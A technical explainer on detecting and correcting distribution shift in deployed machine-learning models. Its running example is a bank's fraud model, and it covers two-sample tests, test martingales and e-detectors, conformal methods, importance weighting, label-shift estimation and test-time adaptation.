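Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of pairs of inputs. A common measure of similarity is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets the scale, and a usual choice is the median distance between inputs. The squared statistic is

MMD² = (average k between two old inputs) + (average k between two new inputs) − 2 × (average k between an old input and a new one)

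If both sets come from the same source, the three averages should be about equal and MMD² should be close to zero. A permutation test shows how large a value chance alone could produce:

1. The bank calculates MMD² for the real old and new inputs.
2. It pools the inputs, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and calculates MMD² again.
3. It repeats the shuffle, say 999 times. The p-value is the share of all 1,000 results that are at least as large as the real one, including the real one itself.

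If 12 shuffles match or exceed the real value, the p-value is 1.3%. The amount of computation grows quickly, because 1,000 old and 1,000 new inputs already form about two million pairs.

The bank can also train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using half of each set for training and the other half for testing. If nothing has changed, the classifier's accuracy should be about 50%. With 1,000 test inputs, half of them new, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. The inputs that the classifier most confidently labels "new" also give the bank an idea of what has changed.

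The bank can also test for drift in the outputs of its existing fraud model. Suppose the model flags 80% of frauds and 4% of genuine payments. If frauds rise from 1% to 4% of payments and nothing else changes, the share of flagged payments rises from 4.8% to 7.0%. That increase is more than three standard errors for a day's 1,000 transactions, so the bank could notice the label shift without labels. The test works for any label shift between two classes as long as the model flags them at different rates.

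In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these approaches on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They altered the test sets in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class, and varied the share of images affected. The table shows how often each test detected a shift at the 5% level, averaged over all the alterations.

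| Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, one at a time | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

They tested the output probabilities for each class separately with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With ten classes, each test has to use a significance level of 0.5% to keep the overall level at 5%. Despite the stricter threshold, testing the outputs worked best overall, which is convenient because a bank with a working model already has them.

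The averages combine kinds of shift with very different detection rates. Tests on outputs detected 54% of large shifts with only 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small shifts. The weakest noise went undetected 90% of the time even with 10,000 images. Each kind of shift had only 30 trials at each sample size, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

### Detectable shifts and harmful shifts

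Rabanser and colleagues also found shifts that were easy to detect but harmless. In one experiment, a classifier learned to recognise 100 objects photographed from one side and then received photographs from the other side. The tests detected the change, but accuracy did not fall. They even found a shift in the original MNIST dataset, which was supposedly split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. This difference did no harm, although its p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A tiny p-value means that a change is almost certainly real, but with enough data even a trivial change will produce a tiny p-value.

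How a change looks to a person is also a poor guide to whether it will harm accuracy. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a network on clean digits and tested it on several kinds of altered digits. Only moving the digit within the image consistently harmed accuracy, although to a person this looks like the mildest change.

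To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the examples that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently calls new, and checking the model's accuracy on them. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the examples. However, these are the most unusual examples, so the model's accuracy on them may well be lower than on all new data. The method also doesn't help with pure concept change, because then no input looks new.

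### The cost of testing every day

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level still raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the bank runs such a test every day on new data, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year and has a 21% chance of getting through 30 days without one.

Testing all the accumulated data each day doesn't solve the problem, because every test is another chance for an error. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with coin tosses and a standard test at the 10% level. When they ran the test once, its false alarm rate was about 10%. When they repeated it as tosses accumulated, the chance of at least one false alarm soon rose well above 10%.

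The bank could make each test stricter so that the error probabilities add up to 5%. If the significance level shrinks in proportion to 1/day², the test on day 100 must use a level of about 3 in a million. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because it doesn't account for the overlap between successive tests on accumulated data.

### Betting that something has changed

A test martingale solves the problem with a bet. A bettor starts with £1 and bets on each new observation at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. The bettor can't borrow, so wealth never falls below zero. While nothing changes,

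expected wealth after the next bet = current wealth

Great wealth is therefore evidence of change. Ville's inequality, from 1939, says how strong it is:

probability that wealth ever reaches c ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching £100. Average wealth still can't exceed the initial £1. If the probability of reaching £100 were more than 1%, those cases alone would bring the average above £1. The bank can therefore check the bettor's wealth after every transaction indefinitely, and an alarm set at £100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely.

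Suppose the fraud model's normal error rate is 5% and the bettor wagers that it has risen to 10%. Each mistake multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. At a 5% error rate, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If the error rate is 10%, wealth typically grows by about 2.1% per transaction and reaches £100 after about 220 transactions.

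This assumes that the change comes at the start. While the error rate stays at 5%, typical wealth shrinks by 1.7% per transaction, and only rare lucky streaks keep the average at £1. After 10,000 normal transactions, the bettor has almost nothing left and needs about 8,300 transactions at the higher error rate to reach £100. A long stable history therefore delays the alarm, as it does with DDM.

### Restarts and e-detectors

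A remedy is to let a new bettor start with £1 at every transaction and add up everyone's wealth. Bettors who start just after a change have no losses to recover. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed a general theory of such sums. An e-detector is a process M that never falls below zero and satisfies

E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every rule τ for deciding when to stop, as long as nothing has changed. The sum qualifies because by time τ the bettors have put in £τ between them, and fair bets can't increase that on average.

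The alarm goes off when M reaches c, so the average time to a false alarm is at least c transactions. To average at least a year between false alarms at 1,000 transactions a day, the bank needs a threshold of 365,000. A bettor who starts right after the error rate rises to 10% typically reaches this threshold alone within about 620 transactions, no matter when the change happens. CUSUM is similar, but follows only the most successful bettor.

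Shin and colleagues applied an e-detector to the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points and that the team's average margin was initially −1 or worse. The method did not require the games to be independent or equally variable. They set the threshold at 1,000 games, which allowed a false alarm less than once in ten seasons on average. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

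If new stakes are added forever, however, a false alarm is certain eventually. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show how to keep the chance of ever having one below 1%. The initial stakes must total no more than £1, so later bettors start with less. A bettor who joins after 10,000 transactions might start with about 1/10,000 of a pound and would need at least 670 transactions after the change to reach £100, compared with 8,300 for a single bettor. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the length of the stable history.

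### Betting on ranks

These bets require some knowledge of what is normal, such as a 5% error rate. Conformal test martingales avoid this by comparing each example with all the earlier ones. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) credits Ho (2005) with the first attempt to detect changes this way. In the version of Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, the learner does the following for each example:

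1. It gives the example a score, such as the true value minus the model's prediction.
2. It calculates the fraction of all scores so far that are lower, and breaks ties at random. This fraction is the conformal p-value.
3. It bets that p-values will tend to be low or high, or doesn't bet. A bet on low p-values multiplies wealth by 1.5 − p, and a bet on high ones by 0.5 + p.

If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Both bets are then fair, whatever the distribution of the data.

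Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red wines. With an alarm threshold of 100 and a random forest model, the median alarm came after 70 red wines. The delay depended heavily on how each wine was scored. A score that ignored the sign of the model's error raised the delay to 222 wines, probably because the errors on red wines tended to go in one direction. The fastest score used no labels, only the distance from each wine to its nearest neighbour in the training data, and raised the alarm after 29 wines. But it would have raised the same alarm even if the model had predicted the red wines perfectly.

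The evidence of a change can also stop growing. Suppose every score after a change is higher than every score before it. The first new p-values are close to 1, but once there are as many new examples as old ones, new p-values are spread over the upper half of the range. When the old examples are only 1% of the total, the p-values cover 99% of the range, and the bettor can hardly profit from them. In some of the wine experiments, wealth stopped growing as red wines became the new normal. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that an early change is a general problem for such methods, because the data from before it become a negligible fraction of the total. A bank whose source changed right after launch would have to detect the change while its initial data still made up a substantial share of the total.

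When the change comes late, the bettor's earlier losses are the main problem. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the detection delay of an ordinary conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the length of the stable history. In their simulation of a shifted average, restarting the bets made detection up to about 350 times faster. They also prove that a version that learns its own scores detects sufficiently late changes about as fast as any method can. This result holds in the limit of very long histories and assumes independent examples, so it may be of little use to a bank in its first month.

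### Tracking the error rate itself

A conformal martingale raises an alarm when the distribution of scores changes, even if the model improves. Podkopaev and Ramdas test directly for harm:

1. Before launch, the bank calculates an upper confidence limit for the model's error rate on held-out labelled data.
2. After launch, it keeps a lower confidence limit for the current error rate, built so that the probability of its ever being too high is small.
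3. It raises an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance that it chose in advance.

The data may drift in any way, provided that examples are independent and the loss has a fixed maximum. The main weakness is that, under drift, "current" means the average since launch. Suppose the tolerance is five points and the model's error rate is 5% for a year, then jumps to 20%. The average doesn't pass 10% for another six months, even with no uncertainty about either figure. The bank can start a new test at every step, as with the bettors, but then it gives up the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. For a related method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the larger the rise in loss, the shorter the expected delay.

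*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts conformal martingales to tolerate mild covariate shift. A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, runs alongside the main one. When the second martingale detects a shift, the main one starts weighting old examples by how common such inputs have become, and calculates its p-values from the weighted scores. The main martingale then raises an alarm only if the weighting fails to explain the new scores.

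Comparing the two martingales also helps identify the cause of an alarm. If both raise one, the cause is probably a covariate shift too extreme for weighting to correct; if only the main one does, it is probably concept change. This rule could mislead a bank whose customers and fraudsters change at the same time, because the shift in inputs would hide the concept change.

In a test on medical spending data, a mild shift left the model's prediction intervals as reliable as before. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. Prinster and colleagues also compared WATCH with risk tracking on concept changes in three datasets. The table shows the average number of examples between the change and the alarm.

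| Dataset | WATCH, at most 1% chance of any false alarm | Risk tracking, same limit | WATCH, at least 20,000 examples between false alarms on average | Risk tracking, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast under the stricter limit, but the advantage mostly disappeared under the looser one, except on the superconductor data. Ordinary conformal martingales were as fast as WATCH throughout, so the weighting helps avoid needless alarms but doesn't speed up detection.

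The methods assume different things, and their false alarm guarantees hold only if those assumptions do.

| Method | Assumption while nothing is wrong | Need for labels |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal test martingale | Every order of the examples is equally likely | Only if the score uses them |
| E-detector | The stream meets a stated condition, such as a limit on its average | Only if the stream consists of the model's errors |
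| Risk tracking | Examples are independent and the loss has a maximum | Yes, though they may arrive late |
| WATCH | Labels depend on inputs as before, and the weights are correct | Yes, except for the inputs-only martingale |

Early versions of the WATCH paper left out the assumption that each new example may depend on which examples came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem. They say the experiments are unaffected because the covariate shift setting they studied meets this assumption. In practice, the accuracy of the weights is the greater worry, since WATCH has to estimate them while it runs.

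### Monitoring while labels are late

Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. At the bank, this delay can easily matter more than the choice of detector. If labels take 30 days to arrive, a bettor who needs 220 labels from after a change raises the alarm about 30 days after the change, and a detector twice as fast would save only a few hours.

When labels are missing, banks often use the population stability index, which compares the old and new shares of cases in each score band. It is the sum over all bands of (q − p) × ln(q/p), where p is the old share and q is the new one. Under a common rule, a value above 0.2 counts as a significant shift. Solozobov criticises such thresholds for having no theoretical basis or known error rates. In the earlier example, where fraud quadrupled and the share of flagged payments rose from 4.8% to 7.0%, the index for flagged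 and unflagged payments is only about 0.009. A statistical test would detect this change within a day, but the index would stay well below 0.2 however much data the bank gathered.

The bank can also estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If the model gives each of 100 payments a 90% probability of fraud, the bank can expect about 90 of them to be fraudulent. This works only while the probabilities are accurate. After a pure concept change, the model gives the same probabilities as before, so the estimated accuracy stays the same while the real accuracy falls.

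A few timely labels can correct such estimates. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends risk tracking by using a second model to label unchecked cases. Suppose the second model's labels imply an error rate of 8% on the unchecked cases. On the checked cases, its labels imply 7% but the true labels give 10%. The corrected estimate is then 8 + (10 − 7) = 11%. Estimates from this method are right on average even if the second model is poor, but they are less precise.

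Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered exam-style questions. At each step, the monitor received one question with a true label and 15 without. From step 200, the researchers added questions that a larger model had got wrong. The average error since the start passed the permitted level at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for risk tracking with true labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm came at about step 450. In a similar test on images, a method that used no true labels never raised an alarm. The researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a stricter limit would lengthen these delays.

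A bank may gain less from this method, because it would probably use a second model that was much better at recognising fraud to screen payments. The checked cases must be a random sample, not just the alerts that investigators label first. If investigators check 10 random payments a day, a bettor who starts when the error rate rises from 5% to 10% can detect the rise in about 22 days, about a week sooner than by waiting 30 days for customers' reports.

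## Correcting for drift with weights and recalibration

When a detector raises an alarm, the bank can wait for new labels and retrain, or it can try to make its old labelled data represent the new source. Under covariate shift and label shift, the old examples are still correct but appear in the wrong proportions. Weighting the examples can correct the proportions, but it reduces the effective sample size.

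### Importance weights for covariate shift

Let p(x) be the old probability of input x and q(x) the new one. A model's expected loss on new data is the sum, over all x and y, of

q(x) × P(y | x) × loss(x, y)

Under covariate shift, P(y | x) is the same before and after. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

p(x) × P(y | x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × loss(x, y)

The sum is now an average over the old source, with each example's loss multiplied by its importance weight, w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The bank can therefore use old labels to minimise an estimate of its loss on new payments. Shimodaira proposed this weighting in 2000 and, according to *Stratified Learning* (2021), proved that the fitted model approaches the best one for the new inputs as the amount of data grows.

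Suppose 20% of the initial payments were online, compared with 60% of the new ones. Each initial online payment gets a weight of 3, and each of the other initial payments gets 0.5. The 10,000 initial payments then have an effective sample size of 5,000.

Weights matter most when the model is too simple to fit the true relation. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the model is a straight line. If x had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the old data, the best line for that data is y = 1. If the mean then moves to 1, the best line becomes y = 2x, which has an average squared error of 2 on the new inputs, compared with 7 for the old line. Weighting the old data leads to the better line. A model that can represent x² doesn't need weights, because the same curve is right everywhere. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021)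 also credits Shimodaira with the point that unweighted fitting is the best choice in large samples if the model can represent the true relation.

### Estimating the weights

The bank knows neither p nor q, but it needs only their ratio. It can take the old-versus-new classifier from two-sample testing and convert its outputs into weights. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) gives the formula:

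w(x) = [P(new | x) / P(old | x)] × (number of old inputs / number of new inputs)

If the classifier trains on 10,000 old payments and 2,000 new ones and gives an old payment a 40% probability of being new, that payment's weight is (0.4/0.6) × (10,000/2,000), or about 3.3. The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, because a small error in a probability near 100% changes the weight greatly. The same paper therefore clips the highest and lowest 5% of the weights. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that a classifier with a nearly optimal logarithmic loss gives usable weights if they are also truncated.

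Other methods fit the ratio directly. Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the old inputs resemble the new ones on average, across a large set of features. Least-squares importance fitting looks for a function r that minimises the average of (r − w)² over the old inputs. This seems to require knowing w, but expanding the square gives

(average of r² over old inputs) − 2 × (average of r over new inputs) + a constant

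because the average of r × w over old inputs equals the average of r over new ones. The bank can calculate both averages from its data.

### The cost in effective sample size

Suppose the input is a single measurement with a normal distribution and a variance of 1, and its mean moves from 0 to d. The weight is then

w(x) = exp(dx − d²/2)

Over the old data, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is exp(d²), so the usable fraction of the old data is exp(−d²). 10,000 old labels count as about 3,680 when d = 1, about 183 when d = 2, and about one when d = 3.

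With d = 2, the bank may not notice how small its effective sample is. On average, half of the total squared weight comes from inputs above 4, but a sample of 10,000 old inputs contains an average of only 0.3 such inputs. Most samples contain none, so the effective sample size that the bank calculates from its own weights will usually be too high. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the theory assumes that the learner knows the ratio exactly or that the ratio has an upper limit. The ratio has no upper limit even in this simple example.

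Weighting leaves fewer effective labels as more inputs drift. If ten independent inputs each move by half a standard deviation, d² is 2.5 and the 10,000 labels count as 821. If only one of the ten is related to fraud, weighting by that one alone would keep 7,788. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, therefore train a network to extract the features that predict the label and calculate the weights from those features. On object photographs from several sources, this raised accuracy from 66.7% without weights to 68.9%. With a network already trained on a large image collection, however, their method did worse than ordinary training on three of four targets, for example 76.9% against 87.5%. The two training procedures differ in more than the weights, so this isn't a clean test of weighting, but it does suggest that good features can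 matter much more than good weights.

One compromise raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. In the normal example, this keeps exp(−λ²d²) of the data and in effect trains for a mean of λd instead of d. With d = 1 and λ = 0.5, the old data count as 7,788 instead of 3,680. In the straight-line example, λ = 0.5 reduces the error from 7 to about 3.1, almost four fifths of the reduction to 2 that full weights achieve. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes an alternative that replaces p(x) in the denominator with a mixture of p and q. If q makes up 10% of the mixture, no weight can exceed 10.

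Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, tested such choices on American birth records. They fitted linear models that predict a baby's weight from facts about the mother and the pregnancy. They used labelled births from 2016 and unlabelled births from 2024 for fitting, and other births from 2024 for testing. Their own method averages models trained with 11 values of λ. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in each trial, in thousandths of a squared kilogram.

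| Labelled births | No weights | Full weights | Average over λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.2 | 14.2 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 150 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Full weighting was worse than no weighting at every sample size, and capping the largest tenth of the weights barely helped. But the differences are small, and the samples are tiny compared with a bank's. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that ignoring the shift worked well when data were few and noisy, and that stronger weights became more useful as the noise fell. A bank with 10,000 labels and a simple model has more to gain from weighting than one would expect from the results on births.

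### New inputs without old counterparts

If the bank starts issuing cards in another country, p(x) is zero for those payments and the weight would be infinite. The old data contain no such payments to weight, so the weighted loss leaves out the new customers. The fitted model still makes predictions for them, but these depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

The average weight can reveal the gap. The true weights average 1 over the old data if the old inputs cover everything in the new source. If 15% of new payments come from the new country, the average falls to 0.85. Some fitting methods force the average to 1, which hides the problem. The old-versus-new classifier is a better guide and can pick out the payments from the new country for investigators to label.

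### Why weights can fade in large networks

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after many passes through the data they had no clear effect. The same thing happened when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases.

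The reason is that a large network can classify every training example correctly and then keep lowering its loss by scaling up its outputs. Let m be an example's margin, its distance from the decision boundary, and c the scale of the outputs. With the usual loss functions, a correctly classified example with weight w then contributes about

w × exp(−cm) = exp(−c × (m − ln(w)/c))

A weight of 256 therefore acts like reducing the margin by 5.5/c, which is 0.55 at c = 10 but only 0.0055 at c = 1,000. As c grows, the boundary settles where the smallest margin is as large as possible, whatever the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) worked out the theory behind this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Weights still affect a simple model that can't avoid mistakes, because they influence which mistakes it makes.

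The formula may also explain why Byrd and Lipton could partly restore the effect with an L2 penalty, which keeps the network's parameters, and so c, from growing too large. They objected that the strength of the correction then depends on a penalty unrelated to the shift. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also restored some of the effect, though they could not say why. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't limit c and didn't help.

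Wang and colleagues blame the loss function rather than the size of the network. If the loss falls like 1/m instead of exponentially, every example's loss shrinks by the same factor as c grows, so the importance weights keep their relative effect. They report test accuracy up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy, the usual loss. In their theoretical example of label shift, however, the learner needs the cube of the usual importance weight, so changing the loss adds a setting to tune.

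*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), a replication, found that the weights had lost their effect on the cat and dog images after about 230 passes. It also tested covariate shift, but every method scored about 50% with two classes, which is close to chance, so that result can't be used to judge weighting.

Short training avoids most of the problem. Users typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, whereas the effect of the weights took more than 100 passes to fade. Another option is to change the data, since Byrd and Lipton found that leaving out examples of one class had a lasting effect. To increase the share of fraud, a bank would have to discard genuine payments, but it usually has plenty of genuine payments.

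### Estimating the new label frequencies

Under label shift, each example's weight is its label's new frequency divided by the old one. The bank knows the old frequencies but can't count the new ones before the labels arrive. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) estimates the new frequencies from the existing model's predictions.

Suppose the model flags 90% of frauds and 20% of genuine cases, and 10% of the old cases were fraudulent. It now flags 41% of new cases. If π is the new fraud rate, then

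0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.41

so π is 0.21/0.7, or 30%. Each old fraud gets a weight of 3 and each old genuine case gets 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The old labels keep about 69% of their effective sample size.

The bank can also correct the model's probabilities without retraining. It multiplies the old probability for each label by that label's weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A 25% probability of fraud then becomes 56%.

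With k labels, the single equation becomes k equations, which the learner solves using the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each label for each true label. Lipton and colleagues need three conditions:

- The inputs typical of each label haven't changed.
- Every label in the new data also appears in the old data.
- The confusion matrix is invertible. For two labels, this means that the model flags frauds and genuine cases at different rates.

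The correction can use a biased or inaccurate model, but a poor model makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 new cases and a model that flags 90% of frauds and 20% of genuine cases, the standard error of the estimated fraud rate is about 2.2 percentage points, ignoring any error in those two percentages. If the model flagged 50% of frauds and 40% of genuine cases, the standard error would be about 16 points. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) constructs confidence regions for the weights, and these regions remain valid with limited data, so the bank could check whether a correction is precise enough to use.

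An older method, from Saerens and colleagues (2002), uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions. It is an example of expectation-maximisation, or EM:

1. Start with the old label frequencies.
2. Rescale the model's probabilities for every new case using the current estimate of the frequencies.
3. Average the rescaled probabilities to get a new estimate, and return to step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

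Suppose the model in the example gives only two probabilities, 33% for flagged cases and 1.4% for the rest, which are the fraud rates among those cases in the old data. EM's estimate of the fraud rate goes from 10% to 14%, 19%, 23% and 25%, and eventually settles at 30%. The two probabilities contain no more information than the flags, so the answers agree. When the model gives a wider range of probabilities, EM can use the extra detail. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) points out that the underlying problem is convex, so EM won't get stuck on a wrong local solution.

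EM's weakness is that it needs accurate probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that EM consistently beats the confusion-matrix methods, but only after a separate step has corrected the model's calibration. When a model is calibrated, about 30% of the cases it gives a 30% probability of fraud are fraudulent. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) also finds that EM performs better when data are limited. EM is therefore probably the better choice for a bank with well-calibrated probabilities, while a bank with a crude set of fraud rules could use the confusion matrix.

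Before using either method, the bank must decide what kind of shift it faces. If covariate shift had produced the 41% flag rate, a third of flagged cases would still be fraudulent, and the overall fraud rate would be 14.5% instead of 30%. Both fraud rates are consistent with 41% of cases being flagged. More detailed inputs can sometimes rule out label shift, because under label shift the new inputs must be a mixture of the old frauds and the old genuine cases. Unlabelled inputs can never rule out covariate shift, because it allows the inputs to change in any way.

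### Following label frequencies over time

Fraud rates can keep changing after the first correction. *Online Label Shift* (2023) defines the unsupervised online version of the problem as one where the learner has an initial labelled set and then receives a few unlabelled inputs at each step. The learner keeps re-estimating the label frequencies and adjusts its model to match.

The fraud rate estimate needs its own window of recent payments. Suppose the fraud rate rises steadily from 1% to 4% over a year, while the bank's model flags 80% of frauds and 4% of genuine payments. With 1,000 payments a day, the best window is about 24 days. Random variation then causes an error of about 0.2 percentage points, and the lag causes an error of about 0.1. The bank can follow the fraud rate quite closely before customers have reported any of the new frauds.

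The guarantees for such methods bound dynamic regret. Let V be the total change in the label frequencies over T steps. If the loss is proportional to the error in the estimated frequencies, balancing random error against lag gives an average regret of order (V/T)^(1/3), the same cube-root law as before. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) proves a bound that depends directly on V, whereas earlier bounds depended on how far the best model's parameters move. V is easier to interpret, since a bank may have some idea of how much fraud rates vary.

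The initial labelled set supplies the model and the confusion matrix, so it still has a large influence on these methods after years of unlabelled payments. If the false-positive rate in the example was really 25% instead of 20%, the estimated fraud rate should have been 25% instead of 30%, and no amount of new unlabelled data would correct the mistake.

A similar correction works for models that other people trained. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) uses EM to adjust the outputs of CLIP, a general model that matches images with descriptions, as images arrive. This doesn't require retraining CLIP.

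### Adaptive conformal inference

Weighting is meant to improve the model's predictions, whereas conformal prediction adds an error margin to whatever the model predicts. For a 90% interval, the learner measures the model's errors on past examples and uses their 90th percentile as the margin. If old and new examples are exchangeable, the interval contains the true value about 90% of the time. After drift, the past errors may be smaller than the current ones, which would make the intervals too narrow.

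Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct this with a single adjustable number. Let α be the miss rate that the user wants, such as 0.1, and αₜ the rate that the learner uses to set its interval at step t. Once the true value arrives, err is 1 if the interval missed it and 0 otherwise, and

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − err)

With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so αₜ is steady only when the miss rate is 10%.

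The guarantee follows from adding up these steps. If αₜ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide and can't miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the interval is empty and always misses. So αₜ can never go far outside the range from 0 to 1, and over T steps the average miss rate must satisfy

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

where α₁ is the starting value. With the settings above, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 1,000 steps, this guarantees only that the miss rate is below about 28%. After 10,000 steps, it is between 8.2% and 11.8%. No assumption about the data is necessary, and even an adversary could choose them.

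But a guarantee this general doesn't ensure much about any single prediction. A useless method could hit a 90% target exactly by giving an infinitely wide interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one for this reason. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to each group of cases. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a method that always gets frauds wrong can still be right 90% of the time overall.

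Recovery after a sudden change takes time too. Suppose αₜ has to fall from 0.10 to 0.02 to restore 90% coverage, and the miss rate has jumped to 30%. If the miss rate changes linearly with αₜ in that range, the excess misses halve about every 55 steps. A larger γ speeds this up but makes the intervals less stable. Because the update needs the true value, a bank whose labels arrive after 30 days can't start to adjust until 30 days after the change.

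Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. The adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% coverage for all of them, even for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They plotted four stocks in the main paper because a fixed α clearly failed on them, so adaptation is necessary less often than the plots suggest.

More recent methods also update the past errors from which the learner takes its percentile. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) uses drift detection to decide which past examples should supply these errors. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises old errors to match the latest model, and in its simulations this worked better than only adding new ones. Both address the problem that stored errors may come from an outdated model or source,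 which changing αₜ can't fully correct.

### Test-time adaptation

In test-time adaptation, a network keeps training on unlabelled inputs after launch. TENT, for example, adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. This can help when a dirty camera slightly blurs every image.

However, a confident network can be wrong, and one that gives every input the same label with complete confidence satisfies the objective perfectly. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) notes that online adaptation can still collapse onto a few classes in this way. In one of its tests on corrupted photographs, TENT averaged 24.1% accuracy but only 1.5% on foggy images, while a newer method, ReCAP, averaged 46.9%. The obvious way for a fraud model to collapse would be to call every payment genuine, which would be right 99% of the time.

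Irrelevant inputs can also make the network less accurate. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) mixed foreign images into a stream of corrupted photographs. When the foreign images showed house numbers, a method called OSTTA scored 33.3% on the corrupted photographs, compared with 26.3% for what appears to be the unadapted model. When the foreign images were pure noise, OSTTA scored 12.2%, compared with 25.3%.

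Short tests may miss such failures. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that standard benchmarks are unsuitable for judging long-term stability, and studies which parts of the network to reset and when. *The Batch Size Can Be One* checks whether too many stored examples have ended up in one class. A bank could do the same, but it would have to allow for nearly all its payments truly belonging to one class.

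### When the old labels are wrong

None of these weights can correct concept change. In the earlier example where the label switches from y = x to y = 1 − x, every importance weight equals 1 and the estimated label frequencies stay the same. Weighting therefore leaves the training set unchanged, even though every label in it is now wrong.

A partial change can make the correction misleading. In the example with a 30% fraud rate, suppose fraudsters disguise their payments so well that the model catches only 60% of frauds instead of 90%. It then flags 32% of cases, and the black-box method estimates a fraud rate of 17%. The estimate falls further as the disguise improves. If frauds looked exactly like genuine payments, the model would flag 20% of cases and the method would estimate a fraud rate of zero.

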